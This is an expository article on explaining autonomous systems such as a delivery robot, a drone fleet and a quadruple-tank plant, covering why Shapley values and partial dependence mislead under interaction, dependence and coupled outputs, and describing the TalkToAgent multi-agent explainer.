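# Explaining autonomous systems whose inputs and outputs interact and whose effects depend on context

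## The systems, their variables and their objectives

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions in response to information from its surroundings, with varying degrees of human involvement. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard that applies this definition to self-driving cars, drones and robot toys, and also to software that recommends loans or recognises faces.

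Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Much of this work concerns models that use a set of measurements to produce a single answer, such as a diagnosis or a price. Autonomous systems often read many variables, set several outputs at once and balance conflicting objectives. The influence of any one variable then depends on the values of the others, so a single list of important factors can be wrong for most of the situations the system encounters.

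The problem space is the set of all possible situations, each defined by one value for every input variable. A variable's context is the set of values the other variables have when someone describes its effect. Outputs include the settings a system chooses, such as a pump's voltage, and the quantities those settings change, such as a water level.

### Four systems

*Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a delivery robot that has to cross a building with five locations, some private or semi-private, along paths that obstacles partly or wholly block. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and disturb the occupants as little as possible. In an earlier version of the example, in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020),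 the robot can also switch between full and half speed, and at full speed it risks a collision on any stretch with obstacles.

The drone fleet comes from *DARTSim*, a simulator by Moreno, Kinneer and colleagues. The fleet flies a fixed route over unknown ground and looks for targets, while threats below can shoot it down. It can change its altitude, tighten or loosen its formation, and switch electronic countermeasures on or off. The mission succeeds if the fleet survives and detects at least half of the targets.

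*Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process* (Johansson, Horch and colleagues, 1999) presents the plant of linked water tanks as a laboratory process for teaching. Two pumps supply four tanks, and the task is to hold the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to control a simulated version of this plant. The network takes the four levels and the two deviations from target as inputs and sets the two pump voltages.

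*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car as its running example. A neural network steers the car around obstacles to the end of a track. The car's position, heading, steering angle and speed change from moment to moment. The shape of the track and the positions of the obstacles differ between runs.

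### The loop

Each of these systems reads its variables, chooses an action, changes the world by taking it, and then reads the variables again. Self-adaptive software alters its own configuration while it runs. Engineers who build it usually divide this loop into monitoring, analysing, planning and executing (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, 2026).

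The drone fleet's controller acts once per segment of the route. At the border between two segments, it reads the team's altitude and formation and the reports of two forward-looking sensors, one for targets and one for threats, both of which make errors. A sample controller that Moreno and colleagues supply then applies simple rules. If the sensors report a threat ahead, the team climbs one level. If they report a target and no threat, the team descends. If the threat is in the next segment, the team also closes into tight formation. A change of formation takes effect at once, but a change of altitude takes one period, so the altitude the controller reads at any border is partly the result of its own earlier choices. The reason for an action may therefore lie several segments back.

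The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's location and speed. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as moving to a neighbouring location. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each state. The robot's policy can be a table of states and actions, and the policies for the tanks and the car are neural networks.

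A policy of this kind is usually trained to maximize the total of future rewards, not just the next one. The controller that Kim and colleagues trained discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Each step lasts 20 seconds, so a reward due in 200 seconds still counts for about a third of its value. An action that looks poor when it is chosen may therefore be sound over the next few minutes.

One difference between explaining an agent and explaining a classifier is that an agent's actions can be explained by its plans as well as by past events. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who requests a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot's action could be explained by a past event (someone drank the cold one this morning) or by a goal (so that a cold one remains for later). A classifier has no plans,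 so the second kind of explanation does not apply to it.

### Objectives, weights and utility

An objective is a quantity that the system tries to improve, such as speed or safety. Software engineers call it a quality attribute. Some objectives have natural units, such as minutes for travel time or an expected number for collisions. Intrusiveness has no accepted unit, so a designer has to assign penalties to different kinds of area. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that the sum of these penalties means nothing to a listener. They propose reporting counts instead, for example that the robot will be somewhat intrusive at two locations and not intrusive at five.

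To choose between courses of action, the system needs a way to combine its objectives. A utility function turns them into one score, usually a weighted sum. For the robot of Wohlrab and colleagues it is

u = w_t · u_t + w_c · u_c + w_i · u_i

where u_t, u_c and u_i score travel time, collisions and intrusiveness between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The weights w_t, w_c and w_i give the importance of each objective and add up to 1. Each partial score measures how far the cost lies from the worst cost among the possible routes. A weight of 0.5 on travel time thus has no fixed worth in minutes: if the slowest route took twice as long, a minute saved would count for half as much.

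Learned controllers also have weights on their objectives, though these are less visible. The reward for the water tanks penalises the squared deviation in each lower tank with a factor of 100 and abrupt changes of voltage with a factor of 1. These factors shaped the training, but the finished network doesn't store them separately, so someone who has only the network cannot look them up.

When objectives compete, one policy is seldom best for all of them. A direct route through private rooms may be faster than a detour but more intrusive. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another. A route that is slower, riskier and more intrusive than an available alternative is not Pareto-optimal, and no sensible weighting of the objectives would select it. The choice among Pareto-optimal policies depends on the weight given to each objective.

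Some objectives cannot be measured on a common scale. Moreno and colleagues regard the survival of the drone fleet and the number of targets found as incomparable in principle. Survival has priority because the mission fails without it, but a controller that always favours survival may fly too cautiously to find half of the targets. One could put a value on each target and on the fleet, but nobody knows in advance how many targets lie along the route. A utility function for this fleet would include a judgement that cannot be derived from the data, and anyone explaining the system honestly would have to disclose this.

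### Interaction, dependence and coupled outputs

Two variables interact when the effect of one on an output depends on the value of the other. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) use house prices as an example in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*. Neither longitude nor latitude alone predicts the price of a house well, but together they do, because they specify its location.

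The drone fleet has an interaction that one can read off a formula. If a threat lies in the segment below, the probability that it destroys the team is

d = [max(0, r − a) / r] · f · e

where a is the altitude and r the range of the threat. The factor f is 1 in loose formation and smaller in tight formation; e is 1 without countermeasures and 1/4 with them. Suppose the range is four altitude levels and the formation is loose. At level 1, countermeasures lower the probability from 0.75 to about 0.19. At level 3 they lower it from 0.25 to about 0.06, and at level 4 they change nothing, because the threat cannot reach the team. The question of how much countermeasures help has no answer until someone states the altitude.

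Two inputs are dependent when they tend to take related values in the world, whether or not the system combines them. Distance from the ocean predicts house prices, but longitude and latitude already determine that distance, so a model that has both coordinates doesn't need it. König and colleagues show that the usual importance scores mix such redundancy with interaction.

An autonomous system's policy can itself create dependence between variables. The drone fleet's sample controller climbs when it detects a threat, so a log of its flights will tend to show high altitudes together with reported threats. A reader who did not know the policy might wrongly conclude that flying high brings danger.

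Outputs are coupled when changing one also changes another. In a shower with separate taps, opening the hot tap raises both the temperature and the flow, so anyone who wants warmer water at the same flow has to turn both taps. The drone fleet's outputs are similarly coupled, since countermeasures divide both the probability of detecting a target and the probability of destruction by four.

In the water tanks, each pump feeds one lower tank directly and the other through an upper tank that drains into it. Valves fix the share of each pump's water that takes the direct path. Kim and colleagues found that, under their controller, the level in a lower tank sometimes moved away from a new target before approaching it. They then simulated the opposite behaviour of the pumps. This reduced the initial movement away from the target in that tank but increased it in the other, and made control worse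 overall.

Coupling does not require interaction. In the equations of Johansson and colleagues the two voltages enter as separate added terms, so that at any given moment an extra volt on one pump adds the same flow whatever the other pump is doing. The valve setting, however, multiplies the voltage, and those two do interact. Call the direct shares of the two pumps p₁ and p₂. A standard index of the coupling, the relative gain, is then

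λ = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

With both shares at 0.7, the index is about 1.2, and each pump is the natural choice for controlling the lower tank it feeds directly. With both shares at 0.3, the index is about −0.2, which indicates the crossed arrangement, in which each pump controls the opposite tank. Which pump matters for a tank therefore also depends on the valves. Control engineers call this coupling "interaction", a word that statisticians reserve for effects that change with context.

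### The scope and the source of an explanation

Explanations differ in how much of the problem space they cover. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives the example of a function whose output is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is below zero and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is above zero. A local explanation covers one decision, and might give the contributions of x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is −2. A regional explanation would state that x₁ and x₂ determine the output, with fixed coefficients, wherever x₆ is below zero. A global explanation covers the whole system and has to include all five variables, because each affects the output somewhere. Applied to the single decision, it would wrongly include x₃ and x₄.

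A region is a part of the problem space that is defined by simple conditions and has its own explanation. *GRANITE* (2026) also requires the regions to cover the whole space without overlapping, so that every situation falls under exactly one explanation. Which scope is useful depends partly on the stage of a project. According to guidance from the University of York, developers may want global explanations while they design a model, and local ones may become more important once it is in operation, for instance after an accident.

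Explanations also differ in where they come from. The delivery robot's planner holds an explicit model of the building, the costs and the weights, and Sukkerd and colleagues take the explanation from that model. The planner computed that a route takes ten minutes with an expected 0.8 collisions, so the explanation can include those figures. This requires the designer to write the planning problem in a form that keeps each objective separate and named. The explanation is exact only about the plan. If the model contains the wrong collision probabilities, the explanation still correctly describes why the planner chose a route, even if the route is a bad choice.

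Yaacov and colleagues take the opposite approach with the car. They treat the neural network as a black box, a system whose internal workings can't be inspected, and infer its behaviour by removing obstacles and rerunning the simulation. The method needs no access to the network, so it also works on components from outside suppliers. However, it needs a simulator, and its findings are limited by which cases someone ran and how realistic the simulation is. The drone simulator, for example, leaves out the physics of flight entirely.

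Many cases fall in between. Kim and colleagues explain the tank controller after the fact, but use the layers of its network, the code for its reward and a simulator of the plant. An explainer should record which parts of the system were open to inspection, because a statement about the system's reasons is better supported when it rests on the system's own model than when it is inferred from a pattern in its behaviour.

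### Who asks

An operator wants to know what the system is doing and what it would do if conditions changed. An engineer or safety certifier asks whether the policy is sound across the problem space, including the parts nobody has explored yet. An accident investigator studies one event, and Winfield and colleagues argue that the system should carry a recorder, like an aircraft's, that preserves what happened and, ideally, how the system reached its decisions. Lawyers and expert witnesses build on the investigator's findings. The people a system affects, such as the occupants of the robot's building, may never have agreed to deal with it. For them, the draft standard starts with the principle that the machine should identify itself as a machine, which is more basic than giving reasons.

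Few systems can explain themselves to any of these people unaided. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies on systems that explain themselves and found that most of the approaches are still concepts without practical implementations, and that there is no agreed standard for evaluating them. For now, a person usually has to work out the explanation, with access to some of the system's variables, some of its code and perhaps a simulator.

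## Why one importance score per variable misleads

Feature attribution methods give each variable a number, called an attribution score, for how much it contributed to one output. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 70.6% had used feature attribution, in 16 varieties. About half chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.

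The average effect curve and the Shapley value are two of the best-known summaries of a variable's influence. Both work well when a system's output is the sum of the separate effects of independent variables. Autonomous systems rarely have that form, and examples small enough to calculate by hand show what goes wrong.

### The average effect curve

The average effect curve, which statisticians call partial dependence, describes how an output changes with one variable while the others vary as they usually do. To find one point on the curve, an analyst takes a set of recorded situations, sets the variable to a chosen value in all of them, leaves the other variables alone, runs the system on each altered situation and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values gives the whole curve. If f is the output as a function of the variables, the curve for the first variable is

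PD₁(z) = E[f(z, X₂, …, X_d)]

where E stands for the average over the recorded values of the other variables.

An average effect can differ from the effect in every context. If the drone fleet from the previous section flies in a loose formation, faces a threat range of four altitude levels and spends equal time at levels 1 to 4, countermeasures lower its probability of destruction from 0.375 to about 0.09 on average, a drop of 0.28. The drop is 0.56 at level 1, 0.38 at level 2, 0.19 at level 3 and zero at level 4. An operator who relied on the average would underestimate the protection at level 1 by half. At level 4, the same operator would lose three quarters of the target detections and gain no protection.

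### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used it to explain a model's predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee made it popular in 2017 under the name SHAP. In these explanations, the variables are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the output in the present situation and the average output.

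The calculation reveals the variables one at a time. Before the first one, the best estimate of the output is its average. Each newly revealed variable changes the estimate, and the analyst records the change. Since the change can depend on what was already known, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Write v(S) for the expected output when only the variables in the set S are known. With two variables there are two orders, and the score of the first variable is

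φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

With d variables the formula becomes

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The number of sets doubles with every added variable, so software usually approximates the result. Kim and colleagues used a version called DeepSHAP, which works through the layers of a neural network, to estimate how much each input contributed to the action of their tank controller.

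Much of the method's appeal lies in its mathematical guarantees. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total to be divided.
- Missingness: a variable that never changes v gets zero.
- Symmetry: two variables that always change v by the same amount get equal scores.
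- Linearity: if v is the sum of two games, the scores are the sums of the scores in each.

These properties determine how to divide a total but leave the definition of v open. They also do not guarantee that increasing a variable with a positive score will raise the output.

### When variables interact

Suppose a system multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ · x₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. When x₁ is +1, the output is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages 0. It also averages 0 when x₁ is −1, and the same is true for x₂. Both average effect curves are flat, so a reader would conclude that neither variable matters, although changing either one always reverses the output.

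The Shapley value does register an influence. Here v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) are all 0, because one input without the other gives no information about the product, and v({1,2}) is x₁x₂. The formula then gives φ₁ = ½ · x₁x₂. For x₁ = 1, the score is +0.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = −1, so the same value of the same variable is credited with raising the output in one context and lowering it in the other. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) attributes the factor of ½ to a general rule that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the variables involved, whatever their roles.

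Analysts often rank variables globally by averaging the absolute values of their scores over many situations. For the product, this gives 0.5 for each variable. A second system that computes ½x₁ + ½x₂ also gets 0.5 for each. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the individual scores and the outputs also match. But if x₁ then drops to −1, the sum falls from 1 to 0, while the product falls from 1 to −1. When x₂ is −1, the same drop in x₁ lowers the sum but raises the product. To tell the two systems apart, analysts need either a measure of interaction strength or a split of the problem space into the half where f = x₁ and the half where f = −x₁.

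The drone fleet is a less artificial example. The four altitudes are again equally likely, and countermeasures are on half of the time, independently of altitude. The average probability of destruction is then about 0.23. When the fleet flies at level 4 with countermeasures on, the probability is 0, and the Shapley value divides the difference into −0.16 for altitude and −0.07 for countermeasures. But the threat cannot reach level 4, so switching countermeasures off there would change nothing. Their score comes entirely from the order in which the calculation reveals them before altitude. Although the score is a correct share of the difference from the average, it is a bad guide to whether the fleet needs countermeasures now.

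### When one variable copies another

Now suppose the system reads only one of its two inputs, so f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. The values +1 and −1 again each occur half the time. The situation to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Calculating the Shapley value requires an expected output when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives formulas for two common ways to calculate this expected output. The marginal method keeps the known variables at their present values and draws the unknown ones from their overall distribution, as if the two groups were unrelated. The conditional method draws the unknown variables only from situations that match the known values. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the variables are independent.

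| Known variables | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores are (1, 0) and the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5). To get its value of 0 for x₂ alone, the marginal method has to run the system on the pair x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, which never occurs. The conditional method uses only situations that can occur, but gives half of the credit to x₂, which the system never reads.

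The main argument for the marginal method is that it always gives zero to a variable the model does not use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) reports that researchers regarded the method as an approximation to the conditional one that took less computation, until this argument led them to treat it as a method in its own right. The objection is that the method can evaluate a learned model on impossible inputs, where its output may be arbitrary because it was not trained on them. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that marginal scores put too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data.

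*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that the conditional method is the right choice for finding which variables carry information about the prediction in the world that produced the data. It is unsuitable for working out what would happen if someone intervened on a variable.

The choice between marginal and conditional scores can affect safety in a physical system. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two altimeters and that the system uses only x₁. As long as both altimeters work, the conditional scores correctly show that either reading is enough to predict what the system will do. A reader might wrongly infer that the system has a backup. If the first altimeter fails, the "impossible" case in which the readings disagree occurs, and the system acts on the wrong reading. Only the marginal scores show that the system depends on a single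 instrument. The marginal method therefore suits an engineer who wants to know what the controller responds to, while the conditional method suits an analyst who wants to predict the controller's actions from a log.

Inputs can also depend on each other by design. The controller of Kim and colleagues, for example, takes both the lower tank levels and their deviations from target as inputs. While a target stays fixed, the level determines the deviation. Sampling the two separately produces states that could only arise with a different target.

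Readers often cannot tell which method produced the scores they see. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal one. Readers also cannot rely on how clear the scores seem. Analysts in a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to the variant that draws every unknown variable separately, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

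Dependence causes a further problem when the system has learned its policy. If x₂ copies x₁, the trained model can use either one, and chance may decide which. The marginal scores are then (1, 0) after one training run and (0, 1) after another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that for strongly correlated variables, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and still put every variable in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, which brings reversals below 1% and reports interchangeable variables as tied. The averaged scores suit a developer who wants to know what the training procedure tends to produce, but someone investigating a vehicle crash needs the scores of the network that was driving.

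### When outputs are coupled

Attribution methods usually explain one output at a time. When outputs are coupled, this can give an attribution the wrong sign, as it can in the water tanks of Johansson and colleagues. Here p₁ and p₂ are again the shares of water that pumps 1 and 2 send directly to lower tanks 1 and 2. The rest of each pump's water reaches the opposite lower tank through an upper tank.

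Suppose that someone changes the two voltages slightly and waits until the levels settle. By then, all the extra water sent to an upper tank also passes through the lower tank beneath it. For two equal pumps, the changes in the lower levels are

Δh₁ = c₁[p₁Δv₁ + (1 − p₂)Δv₂]

Δh₂ = c₂[(1 − p₁)Δv₁ + p₂Δv₂]

where Δv₁ and Δv₂ are the changes in voltage and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants of the plant.

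The effect of pump 1 on level 1 now has two possible meanings. If pump 2 stays at its present voltage, an extra volt on pump 1 raises level 1 by c₁p₁. If instead a controller adjusts pump 2 to keep level 2 constant, then Δh₂ = 0, and the second equation gives Δv₂ = −Δv₁(1 − p₁)/p₂. Putting this into the first equation gives an effect per volt of

c₁[p₁ − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/p₂] = c₁(p₁ + p₂ − 1)/p₂

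The first effect divided by the second is the relative gain from the previous section, λ = p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − 1). Edgar Bristol introduced this ratio in 1966. The relative gain array lists it for every pairing of an input with an output. Each row and column adds up to 1, so λ determines the whole array in a plant with two pumps and two levels. *Multivariable Predictive PID Control for Quadruple Tank* (Saeed, Uddin and Katebi) lists two valve settings that Johansson used in the laboratory. The settings give very different results. The table gives the effects as multiples of c₁ per volt.

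| p₁ and p₂ | Effect of pump 1 on level 1, pump 2 fixed | Same effect, level 2 held constant | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | +0.70 | +0.50 | 1.4 |
| 0.43 and 0.34 | +0.43 | −0.68 | −0.64 |

In the second setting the effect changes sign. When pump 1 gets an extra volt, 43% of the added water goes to tank 1 and 57% goes towards tank 2. Only 34% of pump 2's water goes directly to tank 2, so keeping level 2 constant means lowering pump 2's voltage by 0.57/0.34, or about 1.7 volts. The other 66% of pump 2's water goes towards tank 1, so tank 1 loses about 1.11 units of inflow and gains only 0.43. If an operator turns up pump 1 to fill tank 1 while an automatic loop holds level 2, tank 1 ends up with less water than before.

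A Shapley value for level 1 would not reveal this. The two voltages do not interact in the statistical sense, so if they are also independent, pump 1's score is c₁p₁ times the difference between its voltage and its average voltage. An above-average voltage therefore gets a positive score under both valve settings. The positive sign is correct if pump 2 stays fixed, but wrong for the second setting if a controller holds level 2 constant.

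Johansson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb by McAvoy that each input should control an output for which λ lies between 0.67 and 1.50. The first setting meets this rule. The second does not, since even the crossed arrangement of pumps and tanks has a relative gain of about 1.64. Saeed and colleagues simulated both settings with a simple controller for each level. The levels settled in about 60 seconds in the first setting and about 2,450 seconds in the second. If p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, both pumps split their water between the two lower tanks in the same proportion. No combination of voltages can then change one level without changing the other, and λ has no finite value.

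The relative gain describes only small changes around one operating point, after the plant has settled. It does not describe how the levels change while the plant is settling.

### The impossibility theorems

The failures described so far come from interaction, dependence and coupling. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of scores can mislead even when all three are absent. In its setting, a user has the scores for one situation and wants to know how the output would change if one variable moved within a given distance of its current value.

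The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, a set of reference situations such as the training data. When the model is a sum of one-variable functions, a linear method gives each variable the score its own function would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a line from a reference point to the current situation.

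There are two further assumptions. The first is that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, which is nearly always true. The second is that the range of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour in question near the present situation with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The user must decide between two candidate behaviours, for example "the output rises with this variable" and "the output falls". A decision rule has a specificity, the rate at which it accepts the first behaviour when it is true, and a sensitivity, the rate at which it detects the second. Each rate is the worst case over all models with the behaviour in question. Any rule that ignores the model has rates that add up to 1; a coin toss, for example, achieves 0.5 on each. The theorem is that no rule based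 only on complete and linear scores can guarantee a sum above 1.

A score can mislead even when a model has only one variable. Completeness then requires the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. If a model's output rises around x, changing its output far from x can make that average equal f(x), giving a score of zero. The same is true of a model whose output falls around x, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart. Such changes can also produce any other score, so a positive score does not imply that increasing the variable increases the output, and a zero score does not imply that the variable has no effect.

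Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a variable to get a better outcome, as when a loan applicant considers improving a credit score. In spurious feature detection, an engineer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Similar tasks arise in autonomous systems, such as determining whether the fleet should climb or descend, or whether the car's steering responds to a billboard.

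A worst-case guarantee may not tell us much about ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple curves and trained networks. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve in between a quarter and half of cases, under mild conditions on the baseline. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's local behaviour, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The proof applies to a control policy if its inputs are continuous and its network is flexible enough, but none of the experiments involved one, so the error rates may not carry over.

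The gradient does not solve this problem in general either. It reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but many controllers act by thresholds. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses the gradient of a piecewise constant function as its example of a nontrivial but uninformative explanation. The drone fleet's sample controller is such a function. Its output is either to climb one level or not to climb, and its gradient is zero between the thresholds.

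The theorem limits the conclusions that a user can draw from the scores, but later papers do not always describe it correctly. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP satisfies both.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) state the result accurately and argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They keep a form of linearity, drop completeness, and build scores for complex models from scores for very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. The designer can choose the scores for these simple functions, but the results depend on that choice. The choice in their introductory example leads back to partial dependence, which again gives two flat curves for the product of two variables,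 rescaled to fit their setting.

### Querying the system directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to name the task first and then run the model on the inputs that bear on it. To find out whether an output responds to a variable, an analyst can draw values of the variable at random from the range of interest, run the model on each, and report a response if any output differs. This test never raises a false alarm. If the output cannot change faster than L units per unit of the variable, n runs detect a change of size ε within a range of width δ with a probability of at least

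1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five runs have about a 92% chance of finding the response. If ten variables may change together, it takes about 20,000 runs to raise the chance above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially as more variables are added.

Evaluating a small neural network twenty thousand times is quick, but simulating that many missions may take too long. The formula also assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and a controller that acts by thresholds has no such limit. Such a controller could respond within a band of values so narrow that random sampling misses it. In that case, reading the controller's rules is safer, if the analyst has access to them.

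Few explainability papers formally define the task their explanations are meant to serve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as giving any formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve. A definite question can take very little work to answer. For example, checking whether the fleet needs countermeasures at level 4 takes two evaluations of the formula for the probability of destruction, one with countermeasures and one without. Both give zero, so the fleet doesn't need them.

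## Choosing the question and collecting the data

An operator sees the water level in one of the lower tanks move away from its new target and asks why. The operator may want to know which reading led the controller to choose those pump voltages, or what future levels it was aiming for. The operator could also be asking why it did not choose other voltages, whether it would act differently if it gave more weight to keeping the pumps steady, or how to prevent the movement. These questions need different methods, and a correct answer to one can be useless to someone who meant another.

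In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, the targets change at 4,000 seconds. Twenty seconds later, the attribution scores link pump 1 mainly to the deviation in tank 2, and pump 2 mainly to the deviation in tank 1. In a forecast of the rewards, most of the expected penalty comes from tank 2, whose deviation should shrink fastest. When Kim and colleagues instead held the pumps at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds, tank 1 overshot its target and tank 2 fell short. Only this last result helps someone considering those voltages, and an engineer could not learn from any of the three how to get rid of the initial movement.

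| Question | Method family | Access required | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reading mattered? | Attribution scores, or changing a reading and rerunning the policy | Policy to query; logs for realistic comparison cases | Taking a score for the effect of changing the variable |
| What did it expect to happen? | Forecast of future rewards, split by objective | Policy, reward code, and a simulator or the system's own forecasts | Presenting the forecast as what happened |
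| Why not the other action? | Contrastive explanation, often from a simulated alternative | Recorded state, policy, simulator or planner | Comparing with an alternative the listener did not have in mind |
| What would a different priority change? | Planning or training again with other weights | Planner and weights, or reward code and a way to retrain | Rescoring the old policy without looking for a new one |
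| How do we stop this failure? | Changing a suspected cause and rerunning the case | Log of the failure; simulator or test rig | Accepting a plausible cause that nobody has tested |

The data and tools available often determine which question an explainer can answer. Someone who has logs but no simulator can report what the system did in similar situations, but usually cannot say what would have happened if it had taken an action it never took. It is better to say openly that the explanation covers only what the system did than to present it as an account of what would have happened.

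In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. Someone who asks "Why X instead of Y?" wants to know what difference between the two outcomes explains the choice. With "What would happen if …?", the person specifies a difference and wants to know the outcome. Explainers often answer the first question by answering the second, simulating Y and reporting that it turned out worse. If the system is a planner that compared X and Y, this may be the actual reason it chose X. A neural network may never have compared them, in which case the simulation is only evidence that X was the better choice.

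People who ask why a system did something also tend to leave the alternative unstated. Suppose someone asks why the drone fleet climbed. If they mean "instead of staying level", the answer is that the sensors reported a threat ahead. If they mean "instead of climbing and closing into tight formation", the answer is that the threat was not in the next segment. An explainer who is unsure which alternative the listener means should ask.

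The question about failures needs the most caution because it encourages people to look for a single cause. *DoVer* (2025) studies teams of AI agents built on language models, where the usual practice is to have a language model read the log and attribute the failure to one agent at one step. These attributions are untested hypotheses. The researchers intervened in the failed tasks and found that several different changes could each repair the same failure. An engineer may therefore have a choice of repairs, and the easiest one need not involve the step that looks most suspicious in the log.

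### Automating the choice

TalkToAgent, the program that Kim and colleagues built to explain their tank controller, automates the choice of method. It uses five agents based on a large language model. The Coordinator reads the user's question, selects a tool and fills in details such as times and voltages. The Coder writes any new code the tool needs, the Debugger suggests corrections when the code fails, and the Evaluator checks whether the simulated alternative matches the request. The Explainer then briefly describes the results in writing.

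The Coordinator has five tools. One calculates feature importance with Shapley values, and another splits the expected future reward into its components. The other three simulate a counterfactual:

- An action-based counterfactual sets the pumps to stated voltages for a stated time.
- A behaviour-based counterfactual makes the controller's actions more cautious, more aggressive or opposite.
- A policy-based counterfactual replaces the controller with another rule, such as an on-off switch.

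The behaviour-based tool has to turn a word like "cautious" into a number. If aₜ is the voltage in the original run and bₜ the voltage in the altered run, then

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁)

At each step, the pump moves 30% of the way from its previous setting to the original one if α = 0.3, and moves past the original one if α is above 1. An answer about "cautious" control should include the value of α, since 0.3 and 0.8 may lead to different conclusions.

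Kim and colleagues tested the Coordinator ten times on a set of 90 questions. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the Coordinator chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when the prompt included a few examples and 96.6% when it only described the tools. With GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model they tried, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%. Most errors involved behaviour-based requests such as "keep the same action", which another tool could also have handled. GPT-4.1 extracted the details of the questions without error.

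Writing a replacement controller was harder. Kim and colleagues tried ten such requests in seven separate trials and counted a failure whenever the Coder had no valid program after ten attempts. The Debugger reduced both the failures and the average number of attempts. Without it, the Coder often got stuck on the same error, such as combining arrays of different sizes. Some programs ran but didn't do what the user had asked. One was supposed to run pump 1 at full voltage whenever the level in tank 1 was below 0.2, but did so only part of the time. The Evaluator rejected that program, but it is also a language model and could miss such a mistake. The user would then get an accurate simulation of a controller they hadn't asked for.

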